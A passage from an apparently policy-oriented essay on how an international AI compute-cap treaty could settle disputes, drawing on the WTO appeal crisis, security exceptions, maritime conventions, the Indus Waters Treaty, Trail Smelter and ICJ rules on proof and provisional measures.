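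Parties can still appeal a panel report, but nobody is left to hear the appeal. Under Article 16, the members cannot adopt an appealed report until the appeal is complete, so an appeal now blocks adoption indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The report stays public but has no binding force, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. By the mid-2020s, roughly 30 reports were blocked in this way, including some whose appeals were already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped work.

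Both leading AI powers have used the loophole. In January 2023, the United States appealed several rulings against its steel and aluminum tariffs. In August 2023, a panel ruled against the tariffs China had imposed in response. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes this ruling as the first American win after four losses in the steel dispute. China appealed it into the void the next month.

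A few sentences in the original treaty could have prevented the loss of the appeal stage. The treaty could have kept judges in office until their replacements arrived, or let an outsider such as the President of the International Court of Justice appoint a judge if a seat stayed vacant for a few months. It could also have made a panel's report take effect if nobody decided the appeal within a fixed time. This last rule is the most robust because it gives a losing state no reason to disable the court. Some governments might refuse to sign a treaty that made it so hard to escape a court they had come to distrust, but drafters would at least discover that before the first dispute.

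In 2020 the EU, China and other members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets members agree to arbitration. A party that wants to appeal can have the panel suspend its work before it publishes its final report. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten then hear the appeal. They rule only on law and should finish within 90 days. Their award binds the parties without a vote of the members, and the WTO's rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it.

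The MPIA has had few cases, but it works. In 2022 arbitrators decided a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries within the time limit. In 2025 they ruled largely against China in a case the EU brought over Chinese court orders in patent disputes. By joining, China accepted binding appeals in advance, at least over trade, which is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI treaty. However, the United States has not joined, and the arrangement covers only disputes between its members.

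Efforts to restore the original system have made little progress. WTO members missed their own end-of-2024 deadline for a fully functioning system. Their March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that a draft declaration on reform postponed substantive recommendations to the next conference and left dispute settlement to further consultations. More countries joined the MPIA, and BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026) lists this among the conference's only tangible results.

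Talks resumed in Geneva after the summer. The Trade β Blog's *Timeline* (2026), updated in October, describes no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. Positions have come closer only on access for developing countries. At a meeting that month, some members complained about having too many reform meetings and wanted to move from process to substance.

### Who decides what counts as security

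Another obstacle, the WTO's security exception, would have remained even with a working appeal court. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must fall into one of several categories, including trade that supplies a military establishment and measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

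The words "it considers" suggest that each government judges for itself. For seven decades no panel issued a binding interpretation of the exception. The first came in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, which Ukraine brought after Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that invoking the exception ended the panel's jurisdiction. The United States, although not a party, told the panel that the dispute was "non-justiciable", meaning that judges had no legal standard by which to decide it.

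The panel rejected both arguments in April 2019. It reasoned that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'", in a passage reproduced in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). A panel decides objectively whether there was a war or other emergency. The government has wide freedom to define its security interests and choose its response, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must at least be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia easily passed this test because of its armed conflict with Ukraine, regardless of who was responsible for it, and won the case.

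That ruling was easier for governments to accept because the state invoking security had won. The next case showed that a state can fail the plausibility test. During the same dispute in which it closed its airspace to Qatari aircraft, Saudi Arabia refused to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programs on a large scale. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, explains that the panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused measures that kept Qataris from hiring Saudi lawyers or coming to Saudi Arabia to enforce their rights. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the refusal to prosecute the broadcaster.

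The United States lost more heavily in December 2022, when panels ruled against its steel and aluminum tariffs, which it had justified as protecting a domestic industry important for defense, and against its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labeled "China". The panels held that neither global overcapacity in steel nor the tension over Hong Kong was grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed them to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals. Kim (2025) reads the panels as limiting this part of the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, political and trade relations, and concludes that US subsidies for chip manufacturing would not qualify.

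### China's complaint about chip controls

The same arguments already apply to AI hardware. In December 2022 China requested consultations over American export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them (DS615). China alleged that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological lead and was restricting goods for civilian use. It also objected that the rules compelled other countries to limit their sales to China.

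The US Trade Representative's spokesperson replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, as reported in *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. In a February 2023 letter letting Taiwan join the consultations, the US ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), added that such issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". The United States took part in the consultations but denied that a panel could rule on the issues under discussion.

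Jaffe considers both the alleged violation and the security defense surprisingly close questions. The United States might struggle to show an emergency as grave as the one in the Russian case. It could instead argue that the chips indirectly supply China's military, a defense that doesn't require an emergency. The scope of that argument was already an issue in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and warned that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". Today, a broad interpretation would cover nearly every advanced chip that a Chinese company might buy.

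China could have requested a panel from February 2023, and the United States could have delayed it only until the Dispute Settlement Body's second meeting on the request. More than three years later, Jaffe reports, the case had not reached a panel. China may see little point in winning a ruling that the United States can block by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. China also restricts exports, including rare earths, and might not want a precedent that other countries could use against it.

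An AI treaty would be much more exposed to this defense than a trade agreement. Most trade has little to do with security, so a security exception need only cover a few cases. A cap on training compute exists for security reasons, and almost any government that exceeded it would claim to be protecting itself. If the treaty included the words "it considers necessary" and left their meaning open, A could admit to a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and argue that its intelligence about B's military research made the run essential. Under the American interpretation of Article XXI, that argument would end the case.

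The simplest solution is to leave out the exception and give states a right to withdraw after a notice period, during which the cap and inspections still apply. A government with a genuine emergency could then leave lawfully, but only openly and before it exceeded the cap. If governments insist on an exception, the treaty could follow *Russia–Traffic in Transit* and have a panel decide whether a defined emergency exists, while the state chooses its response within limits that the panel can check. The United States has consistently rejected this division at the WTO, so it would probably object.

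A treaty's sanctions could lead to a second dispute at the WTO. If members stopped selling chips to A because it had exceeded the cap, A could complain that they had broken their trade obligations. Article XXI protects measures that carry out obligations under the UN Charter, but sanctions ordered by an AI council would not qualify unless the Security Council had imposed them too, and A might have a veto there. Otherwise, the members would have to show that their own security was at stake. Drafters can avoid most of this problem by having every party agree not to challenge the treaty's sanctions at the WTO.

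## Arbitration, neutral experts and the IMO conventions

AI governance proposals often cite the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Robert Trager and others, for example, drew on the IMO and ICAO for their plan to certify states. But the IMO has no court, and its council does not judge disputes between members as ICAO's does. Its rules are in dozens of separate conventions, which treat disputes very differently.

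| Convention | Subject | What happens if two members disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS (1974) | Safety of ships | It has no dispute clause |
| Intervention Convention (1969) | Coastal states' action against oil pollution after accidents on the high seas | Conciliation, then arbitration, if either side asks |
| MARPOL (1973) | Pollution from ships | Arbitration, if either side asks |
| Ballast Water Convention (2004) | Species that ships carry in ballast water | Any peaceful means that both sides choose |

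SOLAS is the closest of the four to a safety treaty for AI, but it has no dispute settlement clause. MARPOL has a strong one in Article 10, which South Africa reproduces in its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986). It lets any party take a dispute over the convention to arbitration if negotiation has failed and the parties have not agreed on another method. Under *Protocol II, Arbitration To The International Convention For The Prevention Of Pollution* (1973), one party starts the process by sending the other a request with a statement of its case. Each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If the respondent names nobody, the IMO's Secretary-General can eventually appoint someone, so refusing to take part delays the case by only a few months. The tribunal has five months to decide, or eight if necessary, and neither side can appeal.

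That would be a good timetable for an AI treaty, but no state is publicly known to have used Article 10, so nobody knows whether arbitrators could meet the deadlines in a difficult case. Governments can also weaken such a clause when they join. Algeria, for example, declared that arbitration requires the prior agreement of all parties to the dispute, which makes it voluntary in Algeria's case. i-law reproduces the declaration, which appears to concern this clause.

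### Help from the Law of the Sea Convention

States can still bring a breach of SOLAS before a tribunal through the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which requires each state to keep its ships up to generally accepted international standards. In practice, these standards include much of SOLAS. If a state let unsafe ships sail under its flag, another member could sue it under the Law of the Sea Convention, and the judges would consult SOLAS to decide what "safe" required. An AI treaty could not rely on a broader convention in this way, because no general AI convention with compulsory jurisdiction exists.

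Members of the Law of the Sea Convention can choose in advance among the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, ordinary arbitration and "special arbitration" under Annex VIII. If two states have made different choices, or none, their dispute goes to ordinary arbitration.

Special arbitration uses specialists as arbitrators. It covers fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and navigation. An international body keeps a list of experts for each field, with the IMO responsible for navigation, and every member may nominate two people per list. Each side appoints two of the five arbitrators, preferably from the list, and the two sides agree on a president from a third country. If they cannot agree, the UN Secretary-General chooses. The two governments can also ask such a panel only to establish the facts, and its findings are then conclusive between them unless they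 have agreed otherwise.

An AI treaty could keep similar lists of experts in compute measurement, model evaluation and computer security. The panel would then understand the evidence without hiring outside experts, which caused so much trouble for the WTO panel in the hormones case. But specialists may be less comfortable with legal questions, such as whether synthetic data counts as training. The procedure also applies only when both states have chosen it. Few states have, and no case under it is publicly known.

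Neither leading AI power is a good example of how the convention is meant to work. The United States has never joined it. China is a party, but it refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea in 2013, and it rejected the award in 2016.

### Detention first, review afterwards

Most enforcement at sea happens without a tribunal. A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, certifies that the ship meets the conventions. When the ship enters a foreign port, local inspectors may board it. They normally accept a valid certificate, but if they have clear grounds to think the ship does not match its papers, they can inspect it more closely. If they find it unsafe, they can forbid it to sail until the owner fixes the problem, and they must notify the flag state. This system, called port state control, is a large part of why SOLAS works without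 a dispute clause.

The owner can challenge the detention afterwards in the port state's courts or before its authorities. Under EU rules, an appeal does not release the ship, and the owner must prove that the detention was undue. SOLAS and MARPOL entitle a ship to compensation if inspectors detained it unduly. The flag state can also ask the port state to reconsider under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, through which European countries and Canada coordinate inspections. It can then ask maritime authorities from three other members to review the case. Their opinion is not binding, but it can lead the port state to correct the ship's record. Inspectors under the memorandum carry out well over 15,000 inspections a year and detain ships in about 4 percent of them, so a detention is an ordinary commercial problem rather than a diplomatic crisis. Challenge inspections for chemical weapons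 have never become as routine as these port inspections.

Port state control works because the ship comes to the inspector. A data center in A never enters B's territory, so B could not copy the practice directly. The treaty would have to give the power to inspect to someone already in A, such as the treaty's own inspectors, or A's regulator if a foreign company was renting the chips. They would accept a certificate from the company's home government unless they had clear grounds for doubt, for example if the building was drawing twice as much power as the declared run needed. The same rule could determine when one country's AI safety institute may re-examine another's results under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend.

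A training run is fairly easy to detain because the company can save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and resume from it later. The main cost is idle hardware. If each chip costs $2 an hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, and an unjustified ten-day hold would cost $48 million. A treaty that promised compensation would therefore have to specify who pays. If the inspector's own government had to pay, it might never order a hold.

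Finished models are much harder. A ship can only be in one place, but a company may have copies of a model in several countries, and sealing one copy does little about the rest. If millions of people already use the model, switching it off would also harm them before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. It may be better to let inspectors freeze new releases and further copying during the review, and to reserve a full shutdown for evidence of serious danger.

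The review has to be quick, or the detention itself becomes the penalty. For some detentions, mainly over fishing and pollution, the Law of the Sea Convention lets the flag state ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the ship's release in return for a financial guarantee. In the tribunal's first case, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines applied on 13 November 1997 for the release of the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had seized. Three weeks later the judges ordered its release in return for a guarantee made up of $400,000 and the cargo Guinea had already unloaded. Guinea took almost three more months to comply. An AI tribunal could work at the same speed, but money would be the wrong guarantee for a dangerous model. The tribunal could instead let the run continue on condition that the company installed meters on the chips.

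### The Indus Waters Treaty

A treaty can also divide questions between an expert and a court. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has done this for longer, and under more strain, than any comparable agreement. It gives Pakistan most of the water from the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab rivers, which flow through territory India administers before they reach Pakistan. India may build hydroelectric plants on these rivers, but the treaty sets detailed limits on how much water each plant can hold back. Pakistan worries that a badly designed dam would let India cut off the flow or release a flood.

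The World Bank, which also signed the treaty, describes three levels for resolving disagreements. "Questions" go to a commission with one commissioner from each country, "differences" to a neutral expert, and "disputes" to a court of arbitration. The neutral expert is an engineer who can decide only the matters listed in an annex, such as whether a plant's design meets the treaty's criteria. The court has seven seats, for lawyers and engineers, and can interpret the whole treaty. Both the expert and the court make binding decisions.

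India and Pakistan did not use a neutral expert until Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar plant on the Chenab. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, in 2005, and he gave his decision in February 2007. He let India keep the gated spillway that Pakistan had opposed, but told it to lower the top of the dam by 1.5 meters, raise the turbine intakes by 3 meters and cut the plant's working storage by about 13 percent. Each government could tell its voters that it had won something, and India completed the plant.

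Lafitte had to interpret the 1960 treaty to decide whether India needed outlets low in the dam. He had to judge how far modern engineering practice could influence the reading of the text, and he gave that practice considerable weight. Pakistan disliked the implications for other dams.

Pakistan took the next case, over the Kishenganga plant, to a court of arbitration in 2010. The court ruled in 2013 that India could divert water for the plant but had to release at least nine cubic meters a second down the original river (Sanan 2025, *The Indus Waters Treaty*). It also restricted how far India could empty the reservoirs of such plants, and treated Lafitte's determination as binding only for Baglihar. India took part throughout, although it argued that the question about reservoirs belonged to an expert. The court held that it could decide a technical question as long as neither government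 had already asked for an expert. This was a reasonable reading of the treaty, but it gave each government a reason to file first.

### Two bodies with the same case

That is roughly what happened next. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan requested a court of arbitration over the designs of Kishenganga and a second plant, Ratle. On 4 October India asked the World Bank for a neutral expert. Its questions were essentially identical to some of Pakistan's, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). (The Permanent Court of Arbitration, or PCA, is an organization in The Hague that provides the secretariat for both proceedings. Despite its name, it is not the judge in either.)

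The World Bank, whose role is mostly to make appointments, paused both requests that December and let them proceed in 2022. India boycotted the court and left its two seats empty, so the court has five members. Pakistan took part in both cases, but told the expert, Michel Lino, that India had copied Pakistan's dispute and removed the legal elements.

Pakistan hoped for a ruling that would "set the rules of the game", in Lino's phrase, for every future Indian plant on these rivers, while India preferred an engineer who would look at one dam at a time. A and B would probably disagree in the same way over a training run. B would want a tribunal to rule that synthetic data always counts, and A would want an expert to find that this particular run was under the cap.

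India has a good argument for its position. Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reads Article IX as a sequence, in which a matter becomes a dispute only if it is outside the expert's list or the expert passes it on. The court rejected this reading in July 2023. It held that the expert has priority only if the World Bank has appointed one before the court exists, and noted that an expert could not grant the interim and declaratory relief Pakistan wanted.

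In January 2025, Lino also decided to continue with his case. He found that India's questions were on the list of matters he could decide, even if answering them required him to interpret the treaty. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025) explains that the overlap with the court did not affect his powers and that he saw no reason to wait for the court. Both decisions are defensible, because the treaty lets the expert decide whether a matter is on his list and lets the court decide all questions about its own competence. But the treaty has no provision for what happens if they reach incompatible answers.

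In an August 2025 award, the court tried to settle whose decisions bind whom. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary, *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025), the court's interpretations bind every later expert, including Lino, while an expert's decisions bind the court only for the plant and the questions that the expert decided. The court also placed the burden on India to prove that its designs comply.

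In May 2026 the court went further into engineering and ruled on how to calculate a plant's maximum working storage. The treaty allows twice the amount a plant needs to generate a minimum level of power, and that amount depends on forecasts of the plant's capacity and demand. An inflated forecast would justify a bigger reservoir. The court therefore required forecasts to be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" and to match how India will actually run the plant, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). The court presumes that a forecast complies if the plant supplies power at peak demand and spreads generation over the week in line with actual demand. An AI tribunal could apply a similar rule to a company that forecasts low chip utilization to get a large run approved.

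Access to the sites depended on consent. Lino visited both Indian plants in June 2024. The court, which India boycotted, could visit only a plant on the Pakistani side and had to reconstruct India's views from old correspondence and public statements. If A boycotted a court, that court would have the same difficulty getting access to A's logs.

### After India suspended the treaty

In April 2025, after gunmen attacked tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. India then asked Lino to suspend the proceedings it had started. He refused, because a suspension would have let one party decide when the case stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and Lino continued without it. The court likewise ruled in June 2025 that neither country could end a pending case unilaterally.

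The dam was more urgent because India was still building Ratle. Pakistan had asked Lino to get India to promise not to pour concrete for the spillway until after a second site visit. In April 2025 he decided he had no power to do so because his authority covered the conduct of the case, not the construction site. But he warned India that it might later have to modify finished work, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026).

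Pakistan then asked the neutral expert to decide the most urgent design questions first. He refused that too, in a December 2025 letter (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, 2025). Because the parts of a dam depend on one another, he thought that deciding some questions early might "fatally compromise" the quality of his decision and would save only a few months.

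The court had the power that Lino lacked. On 31 August 2026 it prohibited India from pouring concrete above specified levels at Ratle until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which he now expects in July 2027, as Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) reported in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*. India must also report changes to its construction schedule. The court ruled the same day that the treaty remains in force because nothing in it allows one side to suspend or terminate it, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*.

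The order may have come too late to preserve much. Under its February 2025 schedule, India was to pour concrete up to the crest of the lower spillway between 14 December 2025 and 31 January 2027. More than 60 percent of that period had passed by the day of the order, though press reports from December 2025 conflicted on whether construction was on schedule. India had already called the May award "null and void", as Scroll's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported. It responded to the August rulings by declaring that the court's pronouncements "will have no effect on India's actions" in its projects, according to Tabla's *Tribunal says India must uphold water sharing treaty*.

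The system settled two disputes while both governments accepted it, and the later proceedings have continued despite a boycott, a withdrawal and an attempt to suspend the treaty. But ten years after Pakistan's request, nobody has decided whether Ratle complies with the treaty. Much of that delay came from the World Bank's pause, for which the treaty set no limit.

### Who should sort the questions

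Drafters can avoid the Indus problem by sending every complaint first to a tribunal, which would refer the technical questions to an expert and decide the rest itself. Neither party could then choose its judge by filing first. The tribunal could also order a pause while the expert worked.

The treaty could make sorting matter less with a simpler rule that requires the expert to report a separate total for each disputed reading of the text. In the dispute over A's company, the expert might confirm 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the main run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ for the later phase, without deciding whether the later phase is training. The tribunal would decide that and immediately have a total of either 0.9 × 10²⁶ or 1.2 × 10²⁶. This works because operations can be added up. Lino did not have this option with Ratle, because changing one part of a dam changes what the other parts need to do.

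Disputes over safety cases are more like disputes over dams. Whether 12 volunteers are enough depends on how capable the model is, which safeguards it has and how much risk the treaty allows, so an expert could not easily make a finding on one point alone. A mixed panel of lawyers and AI specialists, modelled on the Indus court, would probably handle these disputes better than two separate bodies.

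### Trail Smelter

The Trail Smelter arbitration shows how a tribunal can turn a ruling into continuous technical supervision. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulfur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In a 1935 agreement, Canada and the United States gave the case to three arbitrators, assisted by two scientists, and asked the tribunal to assess the damage and decide what controls the smelter should follow.

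In April 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000, but they did not think they knew enough to set permanent controls. They ordered a trial period in which the smelter operated under temporary limits while scientists recorded the weather and the gas. The final decision, in March 1941, used those measurements to set limits that varied with the season, wind and air turbulence. For example, if a recorder near the border showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulfur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulfur an hour. In bad turbulence it had to stop emitting. The cut lasted until the readings fell. Scientists could later revise the regime if one of the governments asked.

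A tribunal that found that A's company had exceeded the cap could similarly order meters installed on the company's chips, test them for a few months against runs of known size, and then set a reading at which any run must stop until inspectors have checked the logs. Nobody would have to bring a new case each time the company started training.

But the Trail Smelter arbitrators had unusual advantages. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage before the case began, and everyone knew which chimneys had caused it. The smelter would also keep operating for decades, so its emissions could be supervised, whereas an AI company that had hidden one training run might do the next in a different building. Even with these advantages and two friendly governments, the case took six years. The tribunal could set controls on the smelter only because the 1935 agreement told it to, so an AI treaty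 should expressly give its tribunal that power.

### Ready-made rules and mediation

An AI treaty could adopt, with a few changes, the optional rules that the PCA published in 2011 for disputes over outer space activities. These rules suit AI well. States, international organizations and companies can all use them, and a tribunal can appoint a confidentiality adviser to examine secret material and report on it without showing it to the other side. The PCA also keeps one list of arbitrators with relevant experience and another of scientific and technical experts, and the treaty could ask it to keep similar lists of AI specialists. The rules apply only to parties that have agreed to them in writing, so the treaty itself would have to make arbitration compulsory.

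China has promoted the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong as an alternative for governments that will not accept any binding procedure. Its founding convention, *关于建立国际调解院的公约*, requires the parties' consent for every dispute, given before or after the dispute arises. Joining the organization does not count as consent. A member can exclude categories of disputes, including any it considers unsuitable for mediation, and a dispute that involves a third state also needs that state's consent. States outside the organization can use it too, so the United States could mediate with China there without joining.

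Either side can leave the mediation at any time by default, but Article 24 allows the parties or another treaty to provide otherwise. An AI agreement could therefore require both governments to continue mediating for 30 days. The convention also bars each side from using the other's statements and offers as evidence in later proceedings, unless they agree otherwise. If A offered to seal a model, B could not quote the offer to a tribunal as an admission. B could still start arbitration while the mediation continued.

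## Writing the rules on access, proof, deadlines and the effect of a ruling

A treaty that assigns disputes to a council, a panel or a mixed tribunal must also specify who may start a case, who must prove what, whether training may continue while the case is pending and what effect a ruling has. Any of these rules can determine the outcome of a dispute before anyone examines the training logs.

### Who may bring a case

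Only states can sue or be sued at the ICJ (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*). An AI treaty that copied this rule would be easy to negotiate, and governments would filter out weak complaints, but also some strong ones. For example, one state might overlook another's training run because it needed that state's chips or wanted its support on something else.

A treaty can reduce this problem by letting any party bring a complaint, whether or not it has suffered harm. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, and the ICJ let the case proceed because the parties to the Genocide Convention owe their duties under it to one another. An AI tribunal might reason the same way about a compute cap, but stating this right explicitly in the treaty would avoid the argument.

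The agency that runs the inspections could also bring cases. It would often have the best evidence, and its complaint would be less likely than another state's to start a quarrel between two governments. The IAEA has a similar power. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the IAEA's Board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council. But the Board consists of governments, so a referral still needs their votes. An AI treaty could let the agency's Director-General file cases without their approval. The accused state would then object that one office had investigated it, accused it and supplied the main witnesses, so the inspectors should not report to the staff who argue the case.

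Such an agency could not sue at the ICJ. It could request a non-binding advisory opinion from the Court, but only if it belonged to the UN system and the General Assembly gave permission. Garay and colleagues point out that another agreement can make these opinions binding, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does.

Developers have a great deal to lose but usually have no access to dispute settlement under the treaty. If the treaty's council orders a halt and A tells its company to stop, the company cannot appeal because it is not a party to the treaty. It can sue A in A's own courts, which may have no power to review the council's order, or it can ask A to take up its claim internationally. A may refuse, or may trade the claim for something it wants more.

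The company's foreign investors probably could not help. In 1970 the ICJ rejected Belgium's claim over Barcelona Traction, a Canadian-registered company that supplied electricity in Spain. Belgians owned most of the shares, but the Court held that the claim belonged to Canada, which had stopped pursuing it years earlier.

Investment treaties offer some companies a separate route, because they let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration without its own government's help. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, describes two claims an AI company might make. It could argue that new rules breached the duty of fair and equitable treatment by defeating the legitimate expectations on which it invested. Or it could argue that the government had indirectly expropriated its investment by destroying most of the investment's value,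 for example by forcing the company to disclose valuable algorithms. The sums could be large, since data centers accounted for more than 20 percent of the value of new foreign investment projects in 2025, according to UN figures that Eftekhar cites.

This route would not help A's company against A, because the investor has to be foreign. It might help if the company had been training in a third country, C, and C shut the data center down to comply with the AI treaty. The tribunal would first have to decide whether the company had made an investment that the older treaty protects, a question Eftekhar leaves for a later article. If the company won, C would normally have to pay it compensation rather than let it resume training, even though C was complying with the AI treaty. The parties can agree that measures the AI treaty requires do not breach their investment treaties with one another,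 but that would not block claims by investors from countries outside the agreement.

A limited right of appeal for developers would be better than leaving them to look for an investment treaty they could bring a claim under. The Law of the Sea Convention already lets companies that mine the deep seabed under contract bring some disputes to a special chamber, and their sponsoring states may take part. An AI treaty could let a developer challenge a halt within ten days on narrow grounds, such as that inspectors had misread a meter, while leaving governments to settle disputes over what the cap means. The halt would have to stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise every developer would have a reason to appeal.

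### Who has to prove what

The side that bears the burden of proof must establish the disputed fact, and it loses on that fact if the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence will often be inconclusive while AI evaluations are as weak as they are now.

Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who bears the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests strong enough to justify a pause.

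Righetti's assumption suits a treaty poorly if B has the burden of proof, because A controls the model, the logs and the testers' access. B would lose many cases because it could not run the experiment. Miotti and Wasil's position has the opposite problem, since a strict duty to prove safety might amount to a ban. They would ideally require developers to show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they concede that developers cannot yet do this and expect regulators to rely on broader risk assessments.

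How much evidence a developer would need depends on how much risk the treaty tolerates. If a model fails at a dangerous task in 300 independent attempts, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failed attempts. These results hold only if the attempts resemble what an attacker would try and the model does not behave differently during tests. If a treaty requires developers to prove safety but doesn't specify an acceptable success rate, the tribunal has to decide how many attempts are enough.

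The burden of proof can also depend on the question. A company that wants permission to exceed the cap is asking for an exception and has time to prepare its evidence, so it should have to prove safety. If B accuses A of a hidden run, B should have to prove that the run took place, because otherwise A would have to prove that no building on its territory had hosted it. B would still need some help with evidence that only A has.

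### Evidence under the other side's control

The ICJ faced this problem in *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. The Court left the burden of proof on Britain and refused to presume that Albania knew of everything in its waters. But the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided they left no room for reasonable doubt, because a state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent other states from obtaining direct proof. Albania had watched the channel closely, and naval experts who visited the area reported that its lookouts should have noticed any minelaying. The Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

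B could argue in the same way from chip deliveries, two weeks of high power use and a new model that performs far better than A's declared training runs can explain. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they might have only one plausible cause. The Court's standard would still be hard to meet in a case near the cap, because circumstantial evidence can show that a run was large much more easily than it can show whether the run used 0.9 × 10²⁶ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

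A tribunal can go further and draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party refuses to produce would have hurt that party's case. The ICJ has been reluctant to do this. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain itself withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from its refusal. The Court's Statute lets it ask for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal, but does not specify what follows. An AI treaty should specify the consequence, because A would nearly always have a plausible claim of secrecy.

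The rule needs limits, because otherwise B would demand A's most sensitive files in the hope that A refuses. The tribunal could first decide that it needs the evidence, then offer A a private inspection by a cleared expert, and draw the inference only if A refuses that too. The treaty should also define what the tribunal may infer. If A withholds the logs of a known cluster, the tribunal could reasonably infer high utilization but not an ability to design pathogens.

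*Corfu Channel* also raises the question of whether a tribunal should admit illegally obtained evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission to collect mines as evidence. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but relied on what the navy had found. If B hacked into A's data center and copied the logs, A would want the tribunal to exclude them, and B would cite *Corfu Channel* in favor of admitting them. Admitting the logs would encourage more hacking, whereas excluding them might force the tribunal to ignore the only proof of a serious violation. One compromise is to admit such evidence only when A has already refused a lawful inspection.

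### Whether training stops during the case

Provisional measures are orders that preserve the status quo until a tribunal decides the case. The ICJ grants them if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights the applicant claims are at least plausible, the measures would protect those rights, and there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

In the dispute over A's run, the treaty's dispute clause would give the tribunal jurisdiction, and delivery records might make the complaint plausible. A halt would plainly protect B's right to have A respect the cap. A and B would argue about irreparable harm. B would say that nobody can reliably recall a model once copies exist. A would reply that the model can do no harm until somebody uses it, so the tribunal should let training finish and order the company to lock up the model. A's proposal is reasonable if inspectors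 control the storage and the model cannot act outside it, but otherwise B has the better argument.

Courts can move quickly. Germany applied to the ICJ on 2 March 1999 to stop the United States from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the Court issued its order the next day. The United States executed him anyway, and the Court ruled two years later that such orders are binding. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine waited 18 days for the Court to order Russia to suspend military operations. A twelve-day AI training run would finish before an order that took that long.

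Compliance is a bigger problem. Matei Alexianu found in 2023 that states complied with about half of the ICJ's provisional measures, and that the rate was falling as the Court took on more controversial cases. Garay and colleagues report that the parties largely ignored the provisional measures in the cases against Myanmar, Russia and Israel.

When a state files a complaint about a training run under an AI treaty, a single judge on duty could decide within 48 hours whether to stop the run. The order could expire after ten days unless the full tribunal confirmed it. If every complaint stopped the run automatically, rivals would abuse the rule. A state that could trigger a ten-day halt once a month would keep another state's chips idle for about a third of the year. But if training continued until the full tribunal met, most halts would be pointless.

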